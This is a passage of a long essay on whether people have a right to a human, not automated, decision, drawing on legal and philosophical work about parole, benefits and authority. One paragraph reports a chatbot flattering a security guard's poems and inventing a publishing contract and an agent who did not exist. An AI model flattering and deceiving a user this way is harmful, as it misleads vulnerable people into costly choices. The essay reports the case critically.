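Under these laws, proof that a machine makes fewer errors than a human is not enough to defeat a person's claim to a human decision. Accuracy can still matter indirectly. A parliament could use Article 22's second exception to authorise automated benefit decisions because they were more accurate, but it would then have to defend that choice and provide safeguards. The laws also give people no right to insist on the machine when the human does worse. The law professor Aziz Huq opposes a general right to a human decision and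 favours a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead.

### When a human decision becomes a signature

Most of these laws apply differently once a human takes part in a decision, which gives companies a reason to add a person who doesn't change the outcome. In 2019 the researcher Ben Wagner called this "quasi-automation", where people serve as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism". Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person who takes the blame for the system's failures a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash.

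For example, Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018 at a Baltimore warehouse with about 2,500 full-time staff. Its lawyer wrote that the system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. In response to press reports, Amazon said supervisors could override the process. But somebody else had chosen what to measure and where to set the threshold. A supervisor who saw only the resulting number could confirm that it was below the threshold, and would have had little basis for opposing the dismissal. A reviewer under SB 947 would be in the same position if her supporting evidence came from the same tracking system.

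Regulators have tried to rule out token human approval. European guidelines require more than "a token review", and under the Dutch regulator's 2025 draft guidance, reviewers must have real authority to overrule the system and must use it when warranted. In California, human involvement exempts a decision from the privacy rules only if the reviewer can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the power to change the result.

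These tests become harder to apply as systems improve. If a system errs in 1% of cases, even a perfect reviewer has about a 37% chance of finding nothing to overrule in her first 100. Her record would look the same as that of someone who approves everything unread. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that she "draws strongly" on the system, since she and the system may both be right for the same reasons. An employer or regulator could learn more by mixing in cases with known errors and counting how many she catches.

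In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price criticise the reasoning behind many of these rules. When lawmakers see that a machine has a weakness, such as ignoring unusual circumstances, they add a human who can compensate for it. They expect to get the strengths of both, but the combined system has failures of its own, such as the inattention of operators who monitor reliable machines. The professors argue that lawmakers should regulate the human and the machine together, as they have done with railways and nuclear reactors, where rules cover training, workload and the design of controls.

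They also argue that lawmakers should decide what purpose the human serves. A human may be there to correct errors, give reasons, take responsibility, slow the process down or treat the person affected with respect, and a design that serves one purpose can defeat another. A reviewer who has to catch a dismissal system's errors needs evidence from outside that system and feedback on her past decisions. If her job is to hear the worker out, she needs time to meet him and the power to reinstate him.

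## Is there a moral right to a human decision when the human errs more often?

A worker may want a person to hear him out before he loses his job, even if she is no better than the software at deciding whether he should keep it. If she makes more mistakes than the software, granting his wish may harm other people as well as him. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether he has a moral right to a human decision even then.

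A parole hearing is a good test, because a mistake in either direction can ruin someone's life. Suppose 1,000 prisoners come up for early release. If released, 600 would stay out of trouble and 400 would commit a serious crime. The parole board wrongly keeps 120 of the 600 in prison and wrongly releases 80 of the 400, so it errs in 200 of the 1,000 cases. A computer system makes half as many mistakes of each kind, wrongly keeping 60 and wrongly releasing 40. These figures are hypothetical, and as with bail, nobody could measure the real ones exactly. But if they were right, would a prisoner still have a moral right to have the board decide?

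### Huq's case against the right

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq argues that there is no such right for decisions that the state makes in large numbers and has enough past data to predict, such as bail, parole and welfare. He thinks machines can't settle moral questions, which leaves many issues in civil and criminal trials to people. He also points out that people shape every machine decision when they choose the machine's data and goal, so a right to a human decision has to mean that a person steps in after the machine has given its answer.

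In his view, accuracy cannot support such a right, because the state owes people a sound procedure, not a correct answer in every case. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, even though juries will convict some innocent people under that standard. A person can demand a process that keeps errors at an acceptable level across all cases, and a machine that errs less often than the official better meets that demand.

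Huq also doubts that taking part in a decision has much value for its own sake. Most criminal defendants speak through lawyers, and those who represent themselves must follow rules they barely understand. He distrusts appeals to "dignity", a word that US Supreme Court justices have used in five different senses, according to a 2011 survey. A prisoner at a hearing has to listen while a powerful stranger, who may simply dislike him, goes over his faults. He might find an impersonal machine less humiliating. The wish for a human decision may also be a habit that our children won't share. Huq isn't convinced that a state is legitimate only if it involves people personally in its decisions about them, but he admits that he has no complete answer to that claim.

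Huq spends longest on the argument that people should have a chance to explain their case to a human. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost federal housing help because an automated background check flagged her by mistake, and it took one conscientious official to find the error. Huq replies that a reviewer who can undo a machine's mistakes can also undo its correct decisions. In studies he cites, probation officers who overrode risk assessments made them less accurate. Some of the people who complain will have been rightly refused but tell a good story, and officials can't easily distinguish them from people like Taylor. People with money and education are also more likely to appeal. If the law lists the facts that count, raising other facts makes no difference. If the machine lacks a fact that does count, Huq would rather add it for everyone than correct cases one by one.

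Appeals would add errors at a parole hearing, as they did with the loan applicants, but here the extra errors are crimes. If all 420 prisoners the system keeps in prison appealed to the board, and the board's errors were independent of the system's, the board would free 48 of the 60 held by mistake and 72 of the 360 rightly held. Total errors would rise from 100 to 124.

Huq more briefly rejects two other grounds for a right to a human decision. One is that machines give no reasons for their decisions. He replies that the state often gives none either, as when the police stop someone or the Supreme Court declines a case. The other is that prediction gives power to governments and large companies. He shares this worry but doubts that individuals could correct the imbalance by refusing machine decisions one at a time.

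In place of a right to a human decision, Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". He means a decision by a system that has sound training data, meets the standards of its industry and respects due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than calibration in statistics, where a forecast is calibrated if events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, he argues that compulsory audits or an ombudsman should enforce this right instead of individual lawsuits.

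Huq's example there is MiDAS, a system that flagged 40,195 unemployment claims in Michigan as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015. About 85% of the flags were wrong. Penalties helped raise the agency's revenue from $3 million to $69 million, so it had little financial reason to look for the fault. When human decision-makers worked with the system, about 44% of the fraud findings were wrong. Huq remarks that this is not much better than flipping a coin, but it is still about half the 85% rate. A right to a human decision would have spared many people a false accusation while they waited for an audit. The example supports that right where the machine errs more often than the human, so it leaves the parole question open.

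Some of Huq's evidence is less conclusive than it looks. After the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. But more variation doesn't necessarily mean more error, and Huq concedes in a footnote that disparities alone don't prove a system flawed. His reply to Catherine Taylor is also incomplete. He says the main question is whether the system was flawed, not whether it erred in her case. That seems fair before anyone discovers the mistake, but once she has pointed it out and an official can easily check it, leaving it uncorrected is a new decision that is much harder to defend.

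He also shows at most that no single ground supports a *general* right. Several grounds together could still support a right in one kind of case, such as parole.

### A right to the machine's decision

The law professor Cary Coglianese goes further in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). He expects that people may one day, at least in some areas, stop calling for human decisions and claim a moral or legal right to a machine's decision instead. Some people now wait years for an official to decide their case, or get only a perfunctory hearing. He adds that customers who settle a dispute with eBay's automated tool are more inclined to return to the site than customers who never have a dispute. But this may be only because frequent buyers have more disputes. A prisoner also has far more at stake than an eBay customer.

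The board wrongly keeps 60 more people in prison than the system would. A prisoner who is ready to go home could reasonably object that the state had a better way of recognising this and chose not to use it.

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, would give people a right to demand AI where it outperforms humans, impose a duty to use it, and in some circumstances forbid human intervention. She wants lawmakers to compare humans and AI not only on accuracy and speed but also on how many people each can serve, how well anyone can explain its decisions and trace its failures, how quickly it improves, and who is liable for its mistakes. Her model is aviation, where aircraft must have accurate instruments and be on autopilot to fly just 1,000 feet above one another. But pilots remain in the aircraft, and holding an altitude doesn't involve judging a person. A duty to use AI would deny a prisoner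 a human parole board even if he wanted one, so it needs a stronger argument than a right to choose AI does.

### Someone who can answer for the decision

Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, defends human judges on grounds that don't depend on their accuracy. He takes the rule of law to require clear, public rules that officials follow, and he thinks its main purpose is to respect people's ability to reason about how to act. On this view, how a judge reaches a decision matters as well as whether the decision is correct. He compares this to Plato's contrast between a doctor who explains an illness and seeks the patient's consent and one who simply prescribes what has worked before.

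One of his objections is that an AI's explanation may not justify its decision. Lex Machina, a program that predicts the outcome of American patent cases, uses facts such as the names of the judge and the law firms. It may often be right, but it does not apply patent law. This objection is weaker at a parole hearing where the only question is whether the prisoner will reoffend, because a statistical pattern is at least a relevant reason for a prediction.

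Answerability matters more there. A judge can commit herself to the law, decide a case and answer for her decision to the person it affects. A system's designers can answer for the system as a whole, but none of them decided to keep this prisoner inside. Tasioulas thinks that even someone who loses has reason to value a judge who takes responsibility. He quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who found that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even when they knew the human might make more errors. Dhami herself prefers the algorithm. Lobel cites similar experiments, in which patients would give up better care to have a human decide, as evidence that people distrust machines irrationally. We can't tell from the preference alone which reading is right. It would count for more if the offenders kept it after learning that the board was twice as likely as the algorithm to hold them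 wrongly.

Suppose the board member has six minutes for the case and dislikes the prisoner. When people object that real judges fall short of the ideal, Tasioulas replies that a human judge at least *could* live up to it, so we can hope for that, while an AI could not. This is little comfort to the prisoner, because if he is owed answerability, he needs a board member who has time to listen and must explain herself, and a right to a decision by just any human doesn't give him one. Tasioulas accepts that his argument doesn't settle the overall question, because gains in consistency and efficiency may outweigh what an AI judge lacks.

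Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, add that a judge should be someone who could herself be judged. A juror knows that she too might stand trial, which makes her verdict a form of self-rule. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would accept robot judges once there are robot defendants. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversibility serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. One such end could be restraint, since people who may face the same treatment have a reason not to make it cruel. A legislature could restrain a machine directly, by limiting what it may decide. The possibility of changing places also does not restrain a hostile board member who is certain that she will never go to prison. The argument from role reversibility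 is stronger for juries, or for putting former prisoners on parole boards, than for officials in general.

### What officials owe the people they judge

Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026) starts from the duties of the person who decides. She argues that doctors owe their patients, and judges owe defendants, more than the right answer. Someone must recognise the person as a moral equal, grasp what the decision will do to that person's life, and take responsibility for it. Otherwise something is missing, even if the AI reaches the same conclusion as human experts. She also thinks that officials diminish themselves when they hand such decisions to an AI, and that citizens who do so may stop feeling responsible for their society.

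Susienka's main argument assumes that the AI and the experts agree, but in the parole example they often don't. A board member who agonises over every case shows the prisoners respect, but a state arguably shows them less respect if it keeps 60 more of them in prison because it prefers a method it knows to be worse. A hurried member doesn't bear the weight of the decision at all, and Susienka doubts that people who merely check an AI's output would bear it for long. She would let people have an AI judge if they want one, for instance because human judges have treated them unfairly, and she accepts that the public may decide some losses are worth it. The duty to the prisoner that she describes is therefore a better argument for letting people choose a human than for requiring a human decision for everyone.

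Susienka also objects to AI judging her by her zip code, her parents' actions and the record of people like her. She says she deserves a judgement about her own case. She goes too far in writing that probability tells us nothing about an individual. An experienced board member also relies on what happened to earlier prisoners, and a hurried one may rely on little more than a stereotype. Huq adds that designers can give a system facts about the individual as well as general ones.

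He thinks the objection has some force when a decision concerns the past. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Martin Smith, a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, can guess from this that the screen is blue now. A friend walks past and sees that it is. If the owner is wrong, he was unlucky, but if the friend is wrong, something may be the matter with her eyes. Only her belief depends on what the screen actually showed. The difference matters for punishment, because if courts convicted people on statistics about their group, nobody could avoid conviction by obeying the law.

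If the board wants to know whether a prisoner hit a guard last year, it should therefore ask witnesses, not look up how often men of his age hit guards. No witness can tell the board whether he will reoffend, so it has to rely on a prediction. But if his predicted risk depends only on his age and his old neighbourhood, nothing he does in prison can improve it. Counting his conduct as well gives him a reason to behave. These are good reasons to restrict the evidence that any decision-maker, human or machine, may use, and the restrictions would protect every prisoner, including those who never ask for a human decision.

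### Mercy

A prisoner may accept that he is a risk and still ask for release as an act of mercy, because his daughter is dying. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. Huq answers that mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it. But a prisoner can have a right to ask for mercy and get a serious answer without having a right to mercy itself. Tasioulas notes that rules can provide for mercy, as when sentencing guidelines treat repentance as a ground for leniency. A machine could apply such rules, at least for the reasons their drafters foresaw.

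Mercy also makes errors harder to count. If the board releases the father and he commits a crime, the release counts as a mistake in the figures, even though the board may have known the risk and accepted it. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study could not defend their errors this way, because the law required them to consider only risk. A parole board with wider discretion might be able to, and it could seem less reliable partly because it is pursuing a different aim.

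But a hostile board member will refuse mercy, and a biased one may save it for people like herself. So mercy is a good reason to let every prisoner plead his case to someone, but not to have the board make the prediction as well.

### How much accuracy may the right cost?

In the parole example, the cost depends on who uses the right:

| Who goes before the board | Wrongly kept in prison | Wrongly released | Total errors |
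| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| A random fifth | 72 | 48 | 120 |
| Only the 400 who would reoffend | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Everyone | 120 | 80 | 200 |

If everyone goes before the board, every 50 hearings add five errors on average. Three more prisoners who should have gone home stay inside, and two more people commit a serious crime. A prisoner who asks for the board can accept the extra risk to himself, as a patient can when she chooses a less reliable doctor. But he can't accept the risk of a crime on behalf of its victim, who has a claim too and isn't at the hearing. Susienka notes that judges also have duties to victims, but concentrates on defendants. Huq points out that when a benefits office gives money to the wrong applicant, a needier one may not get it.

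As at a bail hearing, a free choice would help dangerous people most. A prisoner who plans another crime doubles his chance of release, from 10% to 20%, by choosing the board, while one who intends to obey the law doubles his chance of being wrongly kept in prison. Few prisoners can predict their own conduct so well, but if they all could, the right would add 40 errors, all of them releases of prisoners who commit another crime.

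An absolute right to a human decision would hold however much more often humans erred than the machine. American law may already contain something like it. Huq thinks the constitutional right to a jury would probably rule out a machine's verdict on guilt, and he allows that this may reflect a widely shared moral intuition. But if the system improved to 10 errors in 1,000 decisions while the board still made 200, an absolute right could cause 190 extra errors. Its defenders would have to show that even a hurried or hostile hearing justifies that many errors, and none of the arguments for the right does so.

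A different kind of right would end once the system made some number fewer errors than the human, say 5 fewer per 100 decisions. The prisoners would keep this right if the system were only slightly better than the board, but they would lose it here because the gap is 10. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because a change in the gap from 4.9 to 5.1 would end the right. The gap is also an average, so a prisoner whom the system judges less accurately than the board does should keep the right. The threshold should be lower when the extra errors harm other people than when they mainly harm the person who chooses a human decision.

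The state could instead treat the wish for a human decision as a preference and weigh it against other considerations. If humans make 10 more errors per 100 cases than the AI, every ten human hearings add one error on average, so each hearing would have to be worth at least a tenth of the harm an average error does. If the gap were 1 in 100, it would only have to be worth a hundredth. This approach fits Tasioulas's case-by-case view, but it leaves the weighing to officials, who may want the quicker and cheaper option.

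A right to a human decision protects people better if it can be overridden when the human errs more often, provided that the state must prove the difference in error rates before it can refuse them a human. Under such a right, a patient who wants a doctor's diagnosis would have a strong claim, since most of the risk is her own. A prisoner would have a weaker claim to a parole board's prediction when the system makes half as many errors and strangers share the risk. He could still insist that a person hear his evidence about disputed facts and consider his plea for mercy.

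## What does a person keep if they cannot refuse?

Suppose a benefits agency has proved that its system makes less than half as many errors as its officials, and the law no longer lets claimants have an official decide instead. How much the loss of that power matters depends on what it did for claimants and whether something else, such as an explanation or an appeal, could do the same.

### What refusal gives a person

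In *The Significance of Choice*, lectures published in 1988, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguished three reasons for wanting what happens to us to depend on our choices. The first is that choosing can get us better results. A diner who orders her own meal is more likely to get food she enjoys. The second is that a choice expresses something about the person who makes it. A man may want to choose his wife's anniversary present himself because it will show his feelings and thought, even though she would get something she liked better by choosing it herself. The third is that choosing affects our standing. When people normally decide something for themselves, a person who isn't allowed to appears less than competent.

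Choosing for oneself leads to better results only if the alternatives are less reliable. Scanlon admits that in an exotic restaurant he might eat better if his sophisticated friends ordered for him. When a system is more reliable than a person, she has less reason to refuse it for the sake of better results. She may still have some reason, because the system could do badly in her case or aim at something she doesn't want. Its reliability also doesn't give her the self-expression or the standing that come from making the choice herself.

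A benefits claimant who can't insist on a human official loses little chance to express herself, since that choice would only let her pick who decides her claim, not the outcome. How much standing she loses depends on who else loses the choice. Scanlon thinks restricting people's choices for their own good is easier to justify if most people would choose badly, because then the restriction doesn't mark out one group as inferior. If taxpayers could still insist on an official and benefits claimants couldn't, the claimants would have good reason to feel insulted.

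The philosopher Philip Pettit is concerned with a different danger, that a person's options may depend on someone else's goodwill. His 2009 lecture *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom* begins with Isaiah Berlin's comparison of options to doors. Berlin held that a person is free only if all the relevant doors are open, including those she doesn't try, because otherwise a prisoner could free himself by no longer wanting to leave. Pettit then imagines that the doors are open only because a doorkeeper likes her. If that were enough for freedom, she could free herself by flattering him, which Pettit thinks is absurd. He concludes that she is free only if nobody can close the doors at will.

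Suppose there is a 1% chance that a minister is hostile to a claimant and stops her payments. Otherwise he is friendly and leaves them alone. An independent tribunal that blocks nine in ten hostile decisions would cut her overall risk of losing the money from 1% to 0.1%. Someone who counts only likely harm might think that hardly worth the tribunal's cost. Pettit would think the tribunal important because it would cut the claimant's risk under a hostile minister from 100% to 10%, so she would depend much less on the minister's goodwill.

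An opt-out offers some of this protection, because a claimant can leave the system without asking anyone's permission. But she is no better protected if the official who decides instead can refuse her on a whim.

### Explanations and corrections

In 2015 an accident left Mikhail Arroyo unable to speak, walk or care for himself. His mother, Carmen, wanted him to move into her apartment, but the building's manager turned him down because a screening product called CrimSAFE reported that he had a disqualifying criminal record. No court had ever convicted him. The report didn't give the date, nature or outcome of any charge, even to the manager, so his mother didn't know what she had to disprove.

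In *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham use this case to show that an explanation can help a person act, for example by challenging a false charge. It can also help her understand what happened and decide what to think of it, which they call cognitive agency. They argue that people have a claim to this understanding even when they can't change the outcome. By analogy, a kind lie can wrong someone even if knowing the truth wouldn't have changed what she did.

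An explanation therefore restores some standing, because it treats the person as someone who can judge reasons for herself. It improves her results only if it comes in time and she can act on it. She doesn't need to know the system's full workings. Rubel and colleagues think she may understand enough if she knows that an algorithm was involved, which factors mattered most and what the algorithm's main limits are. But a plausible, wrong explanation can mislead her. Companies may object that explanations are expensive and that most people will ignore them. Rubel and colleagues reply that doctors owe patients information about treatment even though few patients decline it.

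Knowing about a mistake is of limited use to someone who can't correct it. Catherine Taylor, the Arkansas woman who lost housing help, had earlier lost a job at the Red Cross because the screening company ChoicePoint confused her with a woman of the same name in Illinois who faced a drug charge. ChoicePoint had her address and Social Security number, which would have distinguished the two women, but its instant search didn't use either. When she complained, the company said it couldn't alter its sources. She later found at least ten other companies with false reports about her, and one had a policy of never changing records when people reported errors.

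Unlike an override, a right to correct data doesn't conflict with accuracy. If someone checks the correction, the system will make fewer errors, so an agency can't deny the right by arguing that its system is already better than people. The right works only if people can see their data, the agency has a duty to correct it, and the correction reaches everyone who holds a copy. Corrections often come too late. Rubel and colleagues report that employers and landlords rarely reverse a decision after learning that a background report was wrong. The right also can't help someone the system has misjudged despite having correct data.

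### Appeals and recourse

A person who cannot refuse automated decisions needs a way to appeal them. An appeal can improve her results by reversing a wrong denial, and it restores some standing because someone has to listen to her. It also protects her from a hostile agency if the reviewer is independent of it. If she has to appeal to the same official who can cut off her money, she is closer to pleading with Pettit's doorkeeper. Bhorat's *The Right To Be Free From Automation* mentions British proposals for an algorithm ombudsman, who would hear challenges to automated decisions on matters from credit to healthcare.

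The reviewer needs evidence from outside the system, enough time and the power to change the decision. Appeals fail when she approves whatever the system decided, but they can also fail when she overrules it too readily, as with the loan applicants whose appeals raised total errors from 40 to 50. As with overrides, an agency could reduce mistaken reversals by letting reviewers reverse a decision only for a stated reason, such as a false or missing fact or a misapplied rule.

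Recourse means knowing what would have to change for the decision to be different. It usually comes as a counterfactual explanation. Rubel and colleagues suggest that in the Arroyo case, the explanation might be that CrimSAFE rejected Mikhail because of one criminal charge and would have accepted him if he had none. Such an explanation is short and easy to understand, and it doesn't require the company to reveal its code. If a person can change the relevant fact, recourse gives her some control over her future results that an appeal doesn't.

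But Mikhail couldn't change his past, so he could use this information only to dispute the charge. Recourse also fails if the agency changes its model while a person is still working to meet the old requirement. And recourse can encourage people to do things that are bad for them. A claimant who learns that she would qualify if she earned $50 less a week may turn down a shift that could have led to a permanent job.

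### Shared powers and compensation

None of these substitutes lets a person influence what the system counts as a good decision. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 20 claimants and wrongly pays 20 others. Its designers could lower the threshold for paying so that it wrongly refuses 10 and wrongly pays 40. Total errors would rise from 40 to 50, but many people would prefer this if they thought it much worse to leave someone without rent money than to pay someone who doesn't qualify. Better predictions can't determine how to weigh the two errors.

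A say in the system's goals is therefore the substitute that comes closest to restoring expression, though each person shares it with everyone else. A claimant may vote for the lower threshold and lose, or win and still be one of the 10. Having a say also requires real power to change the system. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, cites critics who warn that consulting people without giving them authority over a system can merely make it look legitimate. Whether collective control could make up for the loss of individual control is a question for the theory of self-government.

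People would each keep more power if they could choose among systems. Suppose, as in the earlier diagnosis example, that one system errs in 4% of cases on average but in 15% for a tenth of people, whom it serves badly. A rival errs in 5% of cases for every group. If everyone in that tenth, and no one else, switched to the rival, their error rate would fall from 15% to 5% and the overall rate would fall from 4% to about 3%, without a human deciding any of the cases.

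Letting people choose which system to trust would improve results and restore some of their standing. It would also make them less dependent on any one company. But they would need published error rates for people like them, and the systems would have to differ. Choosing among the companies that held false records on Catherine Taylor would have done little for her. When a person's interests conflict with accuracy, as at a bail hearing, she could also pick the system most likely to err in her favour. A benefits agency is usually a monopoly, so its claimants could not choose another.

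Compensation reduces a person's loss from a bad result and gives the agency a reason to avoid errors, but it doesn't restore expression or much standing. If the agency pays $2,000 for each wrongful refusal, it should be willing to spend up to $2,000 to prevent one. If only a quarter of the victims discover the mistake and claim, the agency's average cost per wrongful refusal falls to $500, and so does its incentive to prevent one. Compensation therefore depends on audits or appeals that find errors, and it works better if claimants don't have to prove that somebody was careless.

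Money also can't restore every lost opportunity. Ji proposes "counterfactual reparation", in which institutions keep records of the assumptions behind their recommendations, give people second chances and help them return to paths that a system closed off. For Taylor, this might have meant another interview at the Red Cross as well as a cheque.

### A guardian who always chooses as you would

Someone might object that people need few of these substitutes if the system already follows their reasons. This resembles the tracking condition, which ties control to whether a system responds to the relevant human reasons. To test the idea, imagine a guardian who runs a man's life and always chooses as the man would have chosen, but whose decisions the man cannot veto. The guardian books the holidays the man would have picked and serves him tea at breakfast if he stops liking coffee.

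There is a good argument that he is still in control, because the outcome depends on what he wants and changes when he changes his mind. He may not need to understand the guardian's reasoning. Ferreira argues in *Inscrutable processes* that people often rely on guidance they don't understand without losing their agency. A child who stays away from a hot stove because her parents told her to avoids a burn just as a child who understands heat does. Patients who follow medical advice they couldn't have worked out themselves achieve more than they would alone. Ferreira accepts that this is second best, since people who don't know why advice is right can't easily extend it to new situations. The argument also holds only if the guidance is reliable.

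Pettit would answer that the man is at the guardian's mercy. If the guardian stopped caring what the man wanted, the man could do nothing about it, so he has a reason to keep the guardian happy. Even if the guardian never changes, the man has also lost something that Scanlon values. The guardian might buy exactly the anniversary present the man would have bought, but the man's wife would be right to think it mattered that he hadn't chosen it.

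The first answer is right about outcomes, but it makes control depend on something the man can't secure. If he could dismiss the guardian or correct its mistakes, it would be more like a good assistant, and he would be in control even if he never had to intervene. If it follows his wishes only because its developers currently want it to, he is only lucky. The hardest case is a machine that nobody could alter and that would follow his wishes however often he changed his mind. Pettit's objection would be much weaker there, because the man would not be subject to anyone's will, though he still wouldn't be making the choices himself. Real systems are not like this, because developers often update them.

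A benefits system should also apply the legislature's rules even when the claimant would prefer that it didn't. It isn't meant to follow her own reasons, so a system that tracks the relevant reasons may still give her no control.

### When a choice is only apparent

*Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* (Rubel et al., 2021) helps to explain what the man with the guardian lacks. Rubel and colleagues understand autonomy as self-government and think two kinds of independence matter to it. A person has procedural independence if she can reason about her situation and her values are her own, so that she wouldn't feel alienated from them if she reflected on how she acquired them. Substantive independence requires circumstances that give her attractive options, some security against arbitrary power, and enough money that nobody can control her through it. If she relies on the state for income,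 officials must not be able to stop it arbitrarily or attach improper conditions.

Rubel and colleagues discuss an example by the philosopher Marina Oshana, in which a wife is happy to serve her husband and has thought carefully about her life, but has no say over the family's money or major decisions. Oshana thinks the wife lacks autonomy, however content she is. The philosopher John Christman would say she has it if she would still endorse her values after reflecting on how she came to hold them. Rubel and colleagues don't choose between these definitions, because they think both the woman's values and her circumstances matter morally. The man with the guardian might have procedural independence but lacks substantive independence.

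*Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology* (2021) argues that a person can be unfree even when nobody interferes with her. One of its examples is a woman who may vote only if her husband agrees, which he does. Another is a voter in a wheelchair whose polling station can be reached only by stairs. A claimant whose appeal depends on an official's kindness is like the woman, and one who has a right to appeal but can't use the online form is like the voter in the wheelchair. A good appeal process has to avoid both problems.

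Ji writes about people who can choose but may be losing the ability to choose well. He takes the term "opting" from Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for facing a life-changing and often irreversible decision while knowing that it means giving up another life. People can also enter a new life by drifting, one small step at a time, or by converting, which in Ji's account means that pressure overrides their judgement. Ji argues that AI can make drifting or converting look like opting. When a system ranks careers and presents one as realistic and safe, a student may feel she chose it freely, though she never examined why the others had disappeared from view.

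One of his examples is a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, promised him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and told him where to meet an agent who did not exist. The guard later took more than 500 pages of printed chats to the company's office to ask for an explanation. He had been free to refuse the chatbot's advice all along, so a veto would not have protected him.

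This case shows that such harm is possible but does not show that it is common, and Ji doesn't measure whether AI has weakened people's ability to choose. He also accepts that families, teachers and markets have always shaped what people want. His argument is most convincing for people with few other sources of advice and little money to recover from a mistake. It is more about careers and other major life choices than about benefits decisions, but it shows that a right to refuse is worth less to someone who can't compare the alternatives.

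### Is an opt-out with heavy penalties better than none?

The law can also offer a choice that few people can afford to use. Suppose a benefit pays $250 a week, or $13,000 a year, and a claimant who wants an official to decide must go without it for 10 weeks, which costs her $2,500. If the system errs in 15 of every 100 cases in her group and officials err in 10, opting out reduces her chance of losing a year's money by 5 percentage points, which is worth $650 on average. The gap in error rates would have to exceed 19 points for her to gain money on average by opting out. In practice, the opt-out would mainly serve people with savings who dislike the system, including many for whom it works well.

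Even so, the opt-out may have some value. A claimant who is almost certain the system will get her case wrong can avoid it, and the agency can compare the system's decisions with officials' decisions in the cases of those who opt out. But the opt-out could leave claimants worse off if the agency treats everyone who stays as having agreed.

Scanlon (2013) argues in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* that having had a choice can weaken a person's complaint about the result, even if she never consciously made it. If a gym warns its members that it is closing and will give away whatever they leave in their lockers, someone who forgets his shoes can't complain much. But Scanlon thinks this depends on whether the chance to avoid the loss was as much protection as the person could reasonably ask for. Collecting a pair of shoes is much easier than living for 10 weeks without an income, so a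 claimant who stays in the system to avoid losing that income can still complain if it misjudges her.

A delay caused by a shortage of officials is easier to defend than one the agency designed to discourage people from opting out. In either case, the agency should pay claimants while they wait if it wants to call the opt-out a real choice. If it won't, it should at least give claimants who don't opt out the same explanations and appeals it would owe them if they had no opt-out.

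### One claimant

Suppose a woman cannot opt out, and the system decides to stop her payments of $250 a week. In one case, her employer submitted the same payslip twice, so the system counted her wages twice. In the other, all the data are correct, but the system wrongly concludes that she lives with a partner because a friend often stays with her and receives post at her address.

| Substitute | Her wages counted twice | A partner she doesn't have |
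| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation | Reveals the mistake | Shows her which conclusion to dispute |
| Correction | Solves the problem | No help, because the data are correct |
| Appeal | Needed only if the agency ignores her payslips | Her main protection |
| Recourse | Could lead her to cut her hours for no reason | Could lead her to see less of her friend |
| Say in the goals | Too slow to help her | Could change what counts as evidence of a partner, for later claimants |
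| Choice of system | None, because there is one agency | None |
| Compensation | Possible once the agency admits the mistake | Possible only if she wins her appeal |

If she gets a good explanation and the agency must correct its data, the double payslip might take a few days to resolve, and an official might not have found it any sooner. She then loses little by being unable to refuse. The imaginary partner is harder, because she has to prove that something isn't true. She needs a reviewer who will hear from her friend, look at his lease, and have the power to overrule the system.

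In either version, she can't have a caseworker assess her from the start or make the agency consider something the rules leave out, such as the unpaid care she gives a neighbour. She also can't stop the agency from replacing the system with one that suits her less.

An appeal that takes eight weeks would cost her $2,000 in missed payments, which she may need for rent long before she wins. The agency could keep paying people until it decides their appeals. If 100 people appeal and 30 win, it would pay $140,000 to the 70 who lose, some of which it might recover. That is about $4,700 for each of the 30 who would otherwise go eight weeks without income they were entitled to. Continuing the payments costs money but doesn't make the system less accurate. It should be a legal right, because if officials could decide whose payments continue, she would have good reason to flatter them.

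## Does being right more often give a machine authority?

A benefits agency that can stop a woman's payments has power over her. It has authority over her only if she has a duty to follow its directives, and she could have that duty even if nobody would enforce them. A mugger can force her to hand over her purse, but he can't give her a duty to do so. If the agency's AI system judges cases better than she or any official could, its accuracy might seem to give her a duty to follow its directives.

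### Advice and orders

A theoretical authority gives people reasons to believe something, while a practical authority gives them a duty to act. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, contrasts a meteorologist with a police officer directing traffic. A driver who ignores the forecast may get wet, but one who ignores the officer's raised hand violates a duty, even if the road looks clear. A system that diagnoses pneumonia is at most a theoretical authority. When a tax system produces a demand for $4,200, somebody is claiming practical authority over whoever receives it.

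Orders also differ from requests. Someone who asks a friend for help with her groceries expects him to weigh the request against his other plans. When a mother orders her son to wash the dishes, she means the order to replace his own judgment about whether to wash them or play tennis. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz uses the term "exclusionary reason" for a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In one of Hershovitz's examples, a baseball commissioner may think about his favourite team as often as he likes, but he must not let his loyalty affect his official decisions.

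### Raz's service conception

On Raz's view, a person has legitimate authority over others when following her directives helps them do what they already have reason to do. He calls this the service conception. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, describes it as the most influential theory of legitimate authority. It has four parts:

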